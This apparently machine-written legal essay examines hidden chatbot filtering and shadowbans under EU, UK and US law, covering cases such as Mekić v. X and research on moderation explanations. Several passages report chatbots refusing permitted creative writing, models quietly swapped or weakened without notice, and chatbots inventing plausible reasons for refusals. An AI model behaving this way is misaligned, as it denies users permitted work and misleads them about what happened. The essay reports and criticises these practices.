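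Philipp Hacker and colleagues made the opposing argument in 2023, writing that a chatbot's text comes from the model, not the user. They cited an eBay ruling by the EU's top court, which held that a host can lose its protection from liability if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting users' offers. A chatbot that writes the content itself is even less neutral. But the ruling concerned liability, so it is weaker authority on whether a service must explain its restrictions. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini raises a similar doubt about whether a service that generates content fits the DSA's idea of an intermediary.

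Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's outputs do not count as hosted information. The answer may therefore depend on what the company restricts:

| What happens | Does Article 17 probably apply? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removes a user's public custom GPT for breaking its terms | Yes, because the user supplied the instructions and files |
| OpenAI closes a novelist's account over her prompts | Yes, if storing prompts makes ChatGPT a host |
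| A classifier blocks a prompt | Unclear |
| The model declines to write a bayonet scene | No, because the user did not provide the missing text |
| A router sends a scene of grief to another model | No, because grief breaks no rule |

The blocked prompt is the hardest case. Article 17 covers suspending a service "in whole or in part" because of information the user provided, and a block arguably suspends it in part because of the prompt. But the user can send another prompt at once, so a court might well see only a declined request. Companies could also reply that a block does not mean the user broke their terms, which is what Anthropic tells its users.

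Article 17 thus fits account closures better than refusals. It could still reduce a chilling effect because, under Schauer's theory, the threat to an account matters more than a refusal.

Article 14 may cover more services than Article 17, since it applies to every intermediary service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that both OpenAI and the Commission have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. OpenAI should therefore have to describe its restrictions on users' prompts clearly, at least for the search function.

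The new risk assessments could also reveal over-refusal, because OpenAI must examine effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Approved researchers could ask for data on refusals and unannounced model changes, which outsiders must now infer from tests. Neither the assessments nor the data would give a novelist the reason her own scene was refused.

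### Personal data and automated decisions

Chatbot users in the EU can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether or not the company is a host. It lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company must normally respond within a month. A novelist could ask for the warnings and risk scores linked to her account as well as her prompts. In the data-protection part of the Dutch case, the court ordered X to disclose information about "reputation scores" and labels on the user's account, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*.

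Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the outcome. The company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the EU's top court held that this means explaining how the company actually used the person's data, in terms they can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough.

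Refusing a bayonet scene is probably not significant enough to qualify under Article 22, but automatically closing an account that holds months of drafts or supports someone's livelihood might be. If a staff member genuinely reviews the case first, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The right of access does little against a filter that a user has not noticed, because she has to ask for her data.

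The EU's AI Act adds little here. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Companies that make general-purpose models must also document them, and those with the most powerful models must manage serious risks. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that these duties do not correspond neatly to the DSA's. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only for some decisions based on high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and credit. It does not require a company to explain why a chatbot refused a story, or to announce that it has switched models or weakened an answer. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, likewise finds the AI Act's rules on transparency and redress inadequate for shadowbans.

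### Compelled disclosure in the United States

Friedmann finds no comparable regulation of shadowbans in the United States, where companies can also challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social networks moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed according to its own standards. Whether a chatbot's answers count as speech is less settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech.

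A company with a right to choose content may still have to disclose facts about its service. The main test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those possible costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a stricter test to other compelled statements.

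The Texas and Florida laws also required platforms to explain individual removals. Florida's required a "thorough rationale" within seven days and allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim. One appeals court found this too burdensome, while another upheld Texas's milder version. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Citing *Zauderer*, it told them to consider whether the required explanations would unduly burden expression, but did not decide that question.

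In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito suggested looking at Europe, where platforms already had to explain removals. The later audits contain evidence for both sides. Facebook submitted more than 180 million statements in six months, which suggests that large companies can produce short, standardised explanations. But the gaps at other platforms make it harder to tell what full compliance would cost, and Florida's requirement of a "thorough rationale" could mean much more work per removal.

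In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that California probably could not constitutionally require social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court did not apply *Zauderer*, because the reports went beyond the terms of a commercial service and made companies express views on controversial subjects. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce these reporting requirements, but companies still had to publish their terms of service.

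Later cases have also depended on what a company must disclose. In August 2025, another federal appeals court considered a New York law requiring social networks to have a policy on hateful conduct, and asked the state's highest court to clarify the law's requirements before it ruled. A duty to publish whatever policy a company already has is easier to defend than a duty to adopt the state's definition of hate. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have made platforms show young users warnings about the health effects of social media.

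Under these rulings, a law requiring a chatbot to name the model that wrote an answer would have a good chance of being upheld, because the information is factual and easy to provide. So would a law requiring a simple notice that a filter had blocked a prompt. A law requiring the company to explain why a war scene counted as "extremism" would be much more like the one California stopped enforcing.

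## Contract and consumer claims over undisclosed filtering

Users can challenge a hidden filter even where no law requires companies to explain their moderation. A subscription is a contract, and a company that secretly provides less than it promised may have broken that contract. Consumer law also makes some fine print unenforceable and prohibits companies from misleading customers. These claims depend on what the company promised, and companies often promise very little.

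### What the terms promise

Gao and colleagues examined the published policies of 14 generative AI tools. All 14 prohibited users from trying to get around the tool's restrictions. Thirteen disclaimed responsibility for what the tool produced, and 12 held users ultimately responsible for their prompts and the results. Only seven mentioned automated filters, and only five mentioned human review. Few described a clear appeal process, and three invited feedback from users who thought a block was mistaken. A user who wanted to sue in late 2024 would have found few company obligations in these policies.

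OpenAI's terms depend on where the customer lives. The *Terms of Use* (2026) apply in the United States and most other countries, while the *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

| Subject | US terms | European terms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | For a breach, a legal duty or a risk of harm | Similar grounds, but OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" |
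| 30 days' notice | Changes to the terms that materially harm the user | Any changes that materially harm the user |
| Quality | "As is", with no warranty | Reasonable skill and care |
| Liability | At most a year's fees or $100, whichever is higher | Losses from a breach of the terms, and other foreseeable losses |
| Disputes | Private arbitration or small claims court | The customer's local courts |

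The European wording gives a subscriber more grounds for a claim. OpenAI promises notice in a passage about changes to its services as well as its terms, so she could argue that it owed her a warning before its safety router began overriding her choice of model. OpenAI could reply that the switches did her no material harm. The European terms also let OpenAI limit a user's access to features if it learns of a violation, but writing a scene of grief does not violate the terms.

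Under a June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the company must email business customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they may then end the contract. People who build custom versions of ChatGPT have much less protection, because OpenAI's *Service Terms* let the company remove their work "at any time for any reason without notice".

The social network X reserved a similar power over its paid features, and a Dutch court refused to enforce it.

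### *Mekić v. X*

Danny Mekić, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, had used X since 2008 and paid $9.68 a month for a Premium account. On October 11, 2023, he shared a news article about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse. His post quoted a warning that the authorities would scan the chats of hundreds of millions of people to catch a relatively small number of criminals. Two days later, other users told him they could not find his account.

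X had not notified him. He emailed the company twice and got an automated reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". In January 2024, after he had sued, X's representative sent a letter identifying the post that had triggered the restriction. X had since reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction.

Pinsent Masons reports that the linked article contained the term "child porn" and that X's software had flagged the post as possible child abuse material. Mekić had criticised a plan for automated scanning, and the software then hid his account by mistake. X said it had safeguards meant to avoid restricting journalists and researchers in this way.

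Mekić represented himself in the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles cross-border claims of up to €5,000. He told the judge that the complexity of an ordinary lawsuit had put him off. X argued that the case was too complicated for the procedure and that compliance would cost it far more than €5,000. The judge held that only the value of Mekić's own claim counted. Otherwise, almost any small claim against a large company could exceed the limit because of its effect on other cases.

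The Court of Amsterdam's *Order of the cantonal court* (2024) describes the contract dispute. While the restriction lasted, X did not suggest Mekić's account when people typed his name, left his posts out of search results and kept them from the timelines of people who did not follow him. X argued that he could still use the main functions, but the judge replied that he had lost functions he was entitled to expect.

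X then relied on its terms, which allowed it to stop providing all or part of the paid service "at any time and for any reason", with or without notice. EU law requires judges to check consumer contracts for unfair terms even if the customer does not ask. The judge did so and found this term unfair because it let X change or suspend its obligations without limit. X therefore could not use the term against Mekić.

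The judge accepted that preventing the spread of child abuse images is important and can justify intervention, but Mekić's post contained none, so X had no excuse. The filter's mistake was a breach of contract even though it was unintentional. X might have won this part of the case if the post had broken a rule.

The judge awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for, the price of about six days of his subscription. X also had to pay €162.43 in costs, more than 80 times the damages.

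The judge found that X had broken its duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to give Mekić reasons for the shadowban, but refused to issue a formal declaration because he now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. The judge awarded the $1.87 for breach of contract, although Leerssen called it the first damages award under the DSA that he knew of. The ruling leaves open whether a user on a free account could get compensation for a shadowban.

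The judge also found that X lacked a proper contact point for users, which the DSA requires. X had two weeks to give Mekić one or pay €100 a day, more than 50 times the damages, up to a total of €100,000.

### The fight over Mekić's data

In a separate case, Mekić used his right to see the personal data that X held about him. On July 4, 2024, the Amsterdam court ordered X to comply or pay €4,000 a day (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). X released notes from Guano, its internal moderation system, but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. It also appealed. Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

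On April 14, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly for Mekić. The judges read the full notes themselves and considered X's objections section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X argued that disclosing his content labels would help people evade its filters, but could not explain how. It also failed to justify withholding the labels produced by its spam filter, some of which were outdated, and the ratings of his reliability produced by its advertising system. The judges found that the ratings did not expose how the advertising system worked.

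X could withhold its employees' names, which Mekić did not want anyway, and the exact time of each automated action. It had to give only the day of each action, because bot operators could use exact times to learn how fast X's defences react.

This approach would help with other hidden filters. A company that wants to conceal how it labelled a user must explain what harm would come from disclosing that particular label. A chatbot subscriber could use the same right to request a record of which model wrote each reply, if the company keeps one linked to her account. The right is less useful against a filter that leaves no such record.

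The case also shows how much effort a claim may take. Mekić, who told Leiden University (2025) that he saw it as a matter of principle, needed two and a half years to get this ruling about a restriction that lasted less than a week. The Dutch consumer regulator had refused to act against X at his request, partly because he was already suing. The Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that courts leave it to the parties to carry out such a ruling, and that the winner can go back to court if the other side does not comply (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*).

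### A larger award in Belgium

In June 2024, a month before Mekić was awarded $1.87, the Ghent Court of Appeal ordered Meta to pay €27,279.03 to Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, for shadowbanning his Facebook page. Meta had reduced the page's reach in 2021 after a series of posts that it said broke its rules.

The Belgian judges reached this result on different grounds. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, explains that they found Facebook's terms clear and valid, and that Meta had correctly applied its content rules to most of the removed posts they examined, though not to one about a terrorist attack. But Belgian law requires companies to perform contracts in good faith, and the judges found that Meta had not. It had told Vandendriessche about violations without stating the consequences of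 each, and he could not contest the shadowban. The judges also noted that Meta had limited his page's free reach but kept selling him advertising.

The shadowban also broke data-protection law. Meta could not show that a person had been involved in the decision, and for a politician who needs an audience, losing reach was serious enough to trigger the EU's limits on fully automated decisions. A novelist promoting a book could make a similar argument, though someone who posts holiday pictures for friends probably could not.

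Vandendriessche received more money than Mekić largely because he had bought advertisements to reach people who already followed him. The judges accepted that the shadowban had made this necessary and that warnings on his page had probably damaged his reputation. Mekić had asked only for part of his subscription fee.

Vandendriessche argued that the shadowban had continued after 2021, because his reach was still well below its 2020 level. Meta replied that it had changed its ranking for everyone in 2021 and that reach depends on many things, including how often a person posts. The judges found this persuasive and limited the advertising costs he could recover to those from 2021.

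### Germany's ruling on notice and reasons

Germany's highest civil court required notice in 2021, before the DSA existed. Two users had sued Facebook after it deleted their posts and blocked their accounts under its hate speech rules. The court accepted that Facebook could prohibit more than the criminal law does. But it struck down the April 2018 terms on deletions and blocks, and Facebook had to restore the posts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021).

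The Federal Supreme Court found Facebook's terms of use invalid because they lacked a fair procedure for deleting posts and blocking accounts. Facebook should have committed to telling users about a deleted post, at least afterwards, and about a planned account block in advance. Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, adds that Facebook had to give the reason, let the user respond and then make a new decision.

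The users therefore won without showing that their posts complied with Facebook's rules. In Amsterdam, by contrast, X lost partly because Mekić's post was innocent. The German approach suits hidden filters better, since a user who doesn't know the reason for a restriction can hardly prove it was wrong. But the German court was weighing users' freedom of expression on a social network, and it might require less of a company whose chatbot declines to write a private draft.

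### European rules on unfair terms and poor service

The Amsterdam judge applied the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which covers standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a company alter its product without a valid reason, but a judge still has to assess each term individually. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually stays in force.

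A company can reduce this risk by making its terms specific. If the company states that messages showing signs of acute distress may go to another model, and that replies from that model will be labeled, customers know the reason for the switch and its limits, which they couldn't learn from a clause reserving the right to change anything at any time.

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019) requires a digital service to match its description in the contract and have the features the company promised. The service must also perform as well as customers can reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account. The directive covers people who pay and many who provide personal data instead.

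Under the same directive, a company can change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the change costs the customer nothing extra, and the company informs her clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for her, the company must also warn her in advance and normally let her cancel without charge within 30 days.

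If the service falls short, the customer can demand that the company fix it. If that fails, she can get part of her money back or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. Damages for other losses depend on national law. The Amsterdam judge did not discuss this directive, but it might have helped Mekić, who was paying X partly to give his posts priority and instead became harder to find.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has similar rules. Paid digital content must match its description, even after an update. British courts might instead treat a chatbot subscription as a service. The company would then have to use reasonable care and skill, and what it told a customer about the service could become part of the contract if she relied on it. Either way, she could ask the company to fix the problem and, if that failed, claim a price reduction. A user of a free chatbot would have a much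 weaker claim, because these rules generally require payment.

Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. Such a fine could matter more to a large company than any individual's refund.

### Deception under US law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under the FTC Act. Its 1983 policy statement sets out what it has to show:

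- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers;
- it would mislead customers who are behaving reasonably;
- it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

If a chatbot displays the name of the model a subscriber chose while another model answers, the display is probably misleading, and people who pay for a choice of models care which one they get. A company that never offered a choice or named its models would be harder to accuse of misleading customers, since it may change how a product works without announcing every detail.

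The first version of Claude Fable 5 is a less obvious case. The model's name was accurate, but Anthropic had promised to announce fallbacks while weakening some answers on AI development without notice. It disclosed this in its long system card, though the FTC generally gives little credit for disclosures that customers are unlikely to see. But the FTC judges advertising aimed at specialists by what a reasonable specialist would understand, and AI developers are the most likely to read a system card. Anthropic also reversed the policy within days, so the question remains hypothetical.

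Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can use state laws such as California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which prohibits a business from claiming a service is of one standard or grade when it is of another. Courts have disagreed about whether that law covers software, so a subscriber might first have to argue that a chatbot is a service.

In February 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into what it called tech censorship. It asked the public how platforms deny or reduce access to their services because of what users say or whom they associate with, and mentioned shadowbans. The FTC suggested that some of this conduct may have been illegal, but a request for comments is not a finding that any company broke the law. If the FTC sued a platform for moderating in ways its terms did not describe, the platform could argue, based on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice*,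 that its moderation is protected speech.

The FTC is separately investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Safeguards could include filters, but that description does not indicate that the FTC is investigating hidden ones.

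### Contract claims and Section 230

To win a contract case in the United States, a customer generally has to show that a contract existed, that she kept her side of it, that the company broke a promise and that she lost something as a result. American courts have no equivalent of the EU's broad test for unfair terms. They can refuse to enforce extremely one-sided terms, but a court in California is more likely than one in Amsterdam to enforce a clause like X's.

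Online platforms also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One provision prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and another protects good-faith decisions to restrict material that the platform considers objectionable.

Courts apply this defence to many complaints about moderation, including some that plaintiffs present as broken promises. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a journalist argued that Twitter had changed its rules without the notice it had promised and then banned her for old posts. A California appeals court dismissed her contract and consumer claims because they would have held Twitter liable for deciding what to publish.

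A federal appeals court was more open to contract claims in *Calise v. Meta* (2024). Users had sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements, arguing that it had promised in its terms to act against such ads. The court let the contract claims continue because Meta's duty came from its promise rather than from its role as a publisher. The two cases are hard to reconcile, and a shadowbanned user would have to persuade a court that her case is more like *Calise*.

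American chatbot subscribers may have stronger claims than social network users, the reverse of the position under the DSA. If a company replaces the model a subscriber paid for, its own system still writes the answer, so the answer is not simply information from someone else. Her complaint is that she received the wrong product. Courts have had little chance to test this argument.

### An invented subscriber

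In a hypothetical case, a novelist pays $20 a month for a chatbot plan that lets her choose the model. She sends 300 messages in one month. While she is working on a widow's farewell, the company sends 15 of them to a cheaper model, but the screen still shows the name of the model she chose. The table shows how changing these facts would affect her claim.

| Question | Stronger claim | Weaker claim |
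|---|---|---|
| What did the company promise? | Its sales page says the chosen model will answer | It promises "access to our models" |
| What did she see? | The name of the chosen model | A label naming the replacement |
| What do the terms allow? | Any change at any time | Switches for stated safety reasons |
| Was the replacement worse? | It scores lower on writing tests | Tests find no difference |
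| What can she prove? | Records show which model wrote each reply | She thinks the prose became flat |
| Why was she using it? | She writes as a hobby | She writes for a living |

If she lives in Berlin, she has a good case. The service did not match its description, and a vague right to change anything would probably not protect the company. Because she pays for a continuing service, the company would have to prove that it met the contract during the period in question. To stop her from cancelling, it would also have to prove that the fault was minor. If it sent only 5% of her messages elsewhere, it might well prove this, and she would get a refund for part of the month.

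In London, she could rely on the description too, but a court would first have to decide whether the chatbot was digital content or a service. In California, her best evidence would be the false name on the screen. An "as is" clause would weaken a complaint about poor writing, but the displayed name would still be false.

She could lose most of these protections because of the table's last row. European consumer law protects people who act outside their trade or profession. Nobody disputed that Mekić was a consumer, but a company could easily dispute that a novelist with a publishing deal or a scientist using a chatbot at work is one. For commercial or business use, OpenAI's European terms also apply California law, require disputes to go to the San Francisco courts, and set the same liability cap as in the United States.

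Professional writers may therefore have the largest losses and the weakest protection. A hobbyist who wastes a weekend on a scene because of the replacement model can seek a small refund. A novelist who misses a deadline might lose thousands of dollars, but she would have to prove that the replacement model caused the delay and overcome terms that exclude lost profits. Vandendriessche's case suggests another route for Europeans, because data-protection law covers people at work as well as consumers. But switching a model for 15 messages is much less likely to count as a significant automated decision than hiding a politician's page for most of a year.

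### Why small losses rarely reach court

The novelist's refund could be tiny. If a judge bases it on the share of messages affected, she would get 5% of $20, or $1, and less if the replacement model's answers were worth something. She could argue instead that she paid extra for the choice of model. If a plan without that choice costs $8, the difference is $12 for the month. Even then, if she spent ten hours on the case and won, she would earn $1.20 an hour.

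The same practice could be worth millions to the company. If 500,000 subscribers each lost $12, the total would be $6 million, but if only ten sued and won, the company would pay $120 in refunds plus some costs. Unless customers can combine their claims or a regulator acts, the prospect of damages gives the company little reason to disclose its filtering.

Under OpenAI's US terms, customers agree to bring disputes individually rather than as class actions. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but few would think to do so before anything has gone wrong. Those who don't opt out can use a small claims court, or try to settle informally for 60 days and then go to arbitration. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them in batches of up to 50. This makes the cases cheaper to run,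 but each customer still has to file a claim. These limits do not bind the FTC or state attorneys general, who can act for the public.

European consumers have better ways to combine claims, though the process is slow. SOMI (2026), a Dutch foundation, announced in October that the Amsterdam court had allowed its case against X to proceed on behalf of all Dutch users. SOMI filed the case in August 2024 and had to show that it could pay for the litigation and would control the claim itself, so it took more than two years to establish that the case could be heard. The case concerns data leaks, targeted advertising and the amount of hate speech on X, not shadowbans.

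A court order with a daily penalty may put more pressure on a company than damages do. X owed Mekić less than $2 for the shadowban, but each day it withheld his data could cost it €4,000. An order to label every reply with the model that generated it would help the novelist far more than a $12 refund. If the company labeled replies for everyone, the order would also help subscribers who had never suspected a switch.

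## Experiments on explaining moderation decisions

A court can order a company to explain its filtering, but the order helps users only if explanations make a difference to them. Researchers have studied how explanations affect whether people understand a decision, think it fair, break the rules again, and keep creating. An explanation can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. For example, a novelist who learns that a platform removed her bayonet scene for gore may understand the decision, think it fair, and never break the rule again, but also stop writing about the war.

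### Understanding and fairness on Reddit

Reddit suits this research because its volunteer moderators explain some removals but not others. Most communities do not notify the author, who can still see the removed post on her own profile, much as a shadowbanned user can.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling et al., 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a post of theirs being removed. Of these, 37% did not understand why the post was removed, 29% expressed frustration and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation or had read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post there again.

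The explanation may not have caused those attitudes. People who read the rules before posting probably already cared more about the community, and moderators who explain their decisions may also make better ones. Only 8.2% of the people the researchers contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold for Reddit users in general.

The content of an explanation also seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gonçalves and colleagues in which pointing people to general community guidelines made a removal seem less fair, while a transparent explanation increased trust. This suggests that chatbot notices that mention only a possible conflict with "content policies" may also seem less fair to users.

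### Later removals and later posts

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study what people did after moderation decisions rather than what they said about them. According to the abstract, which a user reposted in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, explaining a removal lowered the odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for automated moderation, where platforms could never employ enough people to write the explanations.

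In *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, Alsup (2026) describes a newer University of Florida study of about 10,000 Reddit users, which also linked removals to fewer later violations and more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when moderators gave reasons or guidelines. However, Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations can backfire after serious violations.

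All of these studies are observational. The researchers recorded what moderators chose to do and did not assign explanations at random. A moderator may explain a removal to a newcomer who made an honest mistake but delete a repeat spammer's advertisement without comment. The newcomer would probably have behaved better than the spammer even without an explanation. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a user's past removals, but not for a moderator's private judgement of who is worth helping.

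A fall in removals is also hard to interpret if people are posting less, and Jhaver reports in a later paper that the explanations in the 2019 study reduced users' future posting. In a hypothetical example, a user has a 20% chance of losing any given post. Her chance of at least one removal falls from 89% to 67% if she posts five times instead of ten, even though she has learned nothing about the rules.

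Users may have posted less because they were censoring themselves, or because they had learned that some of their posts did not belong. This result conflicts with the survey, in which people who had received explanations said they were more likely to post again. The same three researchers worked on both studies. The records are better evidence of what users did, but they do not show whether the posts users chose not to make would have been allowed.

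### People who see someone else's explanation

When moderators publicly explain why they removed a post, other users can read the explanation too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, looked for effects on these readers in two large Reddit communities, AskReddit and science. They identified 9,732 people who had commented in a thread with a removal explanation in June 2022, excluding those who wrote the removed posts. They compared this group with about 323,000 users who had not commented in such a thread, matching the groups on earlier activity, past removals and vocabulary.

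Over the next six months, the bystanders became more active than the comparison group. The gap was 0.45 on AskReddit and 0.025 on science, or roughly one extra post every two days and every 40 days, respectively, if these figures are posts per day like the activity measures used for matching. The share of comments among the bystanders' posts also rose by about 20 percentage points. Their rate of removals did not change significantly, so there was no sign that they had learned the rules. The Florida study, by contrast, found that people learned from seeing others' posts removed.

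The increase in posting may come from how the researchers chose the groups. The bystanders had all commented in June 2022, which is how they entered the study. Members of the comparison group only had to have posted sometime in the previous six months, and some had probably left by June. The bystanders would then post more than the comparison group afterwards even if the explanations had no effect. Selecting people who had just commented could also inflate the share of comments.

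Even with better matching, the study could not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the removal, because it compares people who saw an explained removal with people who saw none. Separating the two would require a third group who saw a removal without any reason. The researchers also could not tell who had read an explanation, and some bystanders may have commented before it appeared and never returned.

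Jhaver, Rathi and Saha mostly treat the extra activity as good news, but they suggest that people may also have shifted toward comments to avoid removals, thinking that moderators police new posts more strictly than replies. If so, some of the extra activity reflects caution rather than greater engagement.

### Bare refusals, reasons and alternatives

Research on chatbots mostly measures which refusals people like. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies. In 2024, Wester and colleagues found that people considered brief denials more frustrating, and less useful and appropriate, than replies that gave information or redirected them. Chatbots have changed a lot since then, so this result is better evidence of what people want than of how chatbots now respond. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that people disliked unexplained refusals more than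 replies that gave safe general information but withheld dangerous details.

In the second comparison, the more popular reply both gives a reason and helps with the request, so the effect of the reason is unclear. A novelist would probably prefer a slightly tamer battle scene to a flat refusal even if the chatbot didn't explain why it toned the scene down. To learn what the reason adds, researchers would have to compare refusals that offer the same amount of help.

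To study the wording of current refusals, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. They had another model, GPT-5.5, classify the 3,200 responses after checking its labels against human labels on a sample of 100. In 77% of cases, the tested model replied but did not do what the user had asked. The table shows the reasons given in these replies, with invented examples for a war novelist.

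| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals | How it might sound |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful or wrong | 70% | "Graphic killing is harmful, so I won't describe it." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| The company's rules | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow extreme gore." |
| Lack of ability | 1% | "I can't write battle scenes." |

Unexplained refusals are becoming rare. Only three of the models gave no reason in most of their refusals, and all three date from 2024: GPT-4o (92% of its refusals) and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. Across all the models, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% provided some.

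A moral reason often suits the prompts in this study, one of which asked for instructions on paralysing someone with a knife, but it is much less suitable when the filter has made a mistake. A novelist who is told that her scene breaks a rule about gore can look up the rule and argue that fiction is an exception. If she is told instead that the scene is harmful, she is accused of doing harm without learning which rule she supposedly broke.

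This difference could matter under Penney's theory, because a moral reason openly expresses disapproval. Li and colleagues measured how often models moralise but not how users react, so their study does not show whether moralising makes anyone more cautious.

### Refusing writers on purpose

*Beyond Compliance* is the study closest to the novelist's situation. In mid-2025, researchers made a chatbot refuse ordinary requests from 22 creative writers. Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, first answered all three normally and then refused each in six different styles, so every writer received at least 18 refusals. The model's old age matters little here because the researchers dictated how it refused.

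Every refusal gave two reasons: using AI for the task was inappropriate, and an AI could not do it as a human would. It also suggested three alternative activities, such as reading a related story. The writers generally wanted both reasons and alternatives but disagreed about almost everything else. Some wanted the directness of a tool, others wanted the warmth of a friend, and a few liked harsh criticism because it made them "want to take up the challenge".

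Timing also mattered. One writer did not want refusals at the start of a project, when ideas are still unclear, because writers might "give up easier" then. Another found them merely disruptive once the idea was clear. The first remark is the study's closest evidence of a chilling effect, but it is one person's prediction. The researchers did not follow anyone's writing afterwards, and they could not compare explained refusals with bare ones because every refusal included reasons and alternatives.

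The chatbot in this experiment refused because the researchers had instructed it to, not for the stated reasons. The writers had just watched it perform the same tasks, yet some considered the statement about the AI's abilities "objective" or "humbler" than the alternative. The writers tended to accept a false explanation if it matched what they already believed about good writing.

The researchers suggest tailoring refusals, including those that safety rules require, to each user's beliefs. That might reduce frustration, but it would be harmful when the refusal is a mistake. If a chatbot wrongly blocks a permitted scene and then persuades the novelist that a subtler one would be better art, she may drop the original without complaint and be counted as a satisfied user.

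### Whether explanations reduce self-censorship

None of these studies shows that explanations reduce self-censorship. The chatbot studies measure what people like or accept, and a writer who accepts a refusal may be giving up something the rules allow. Fewer removals on Reddit could also reflect self-censorship, because a user who avoids a whole subject will rarely break the rules about it.

Zhou and colleagues' self-censorship score cannot show whether explanations make a difference, because their data include no unexplained removals. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert compared explained removals with unexplained ones and found a fall in posting. If anything, this suggests that explanations may discourage some people from posting, but some of the posts they would have written may have broken the rules.

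### Invented explanations

A Reddit moderator who explains a removal normally knows why she removed the post, but a chatbot may have no information about why a request failed. If a separate classifier blocks a novelist's prompt and she asks the chatbot why, the chatbot receives only her question and the conversation so far, unless the company also passes on the classifier's result. Without that result, the chatbot has no record of which rule applied, or even that a classifier was involved. It can still produce a fluent answer, because it can write a plausible reason for almost any refusal.

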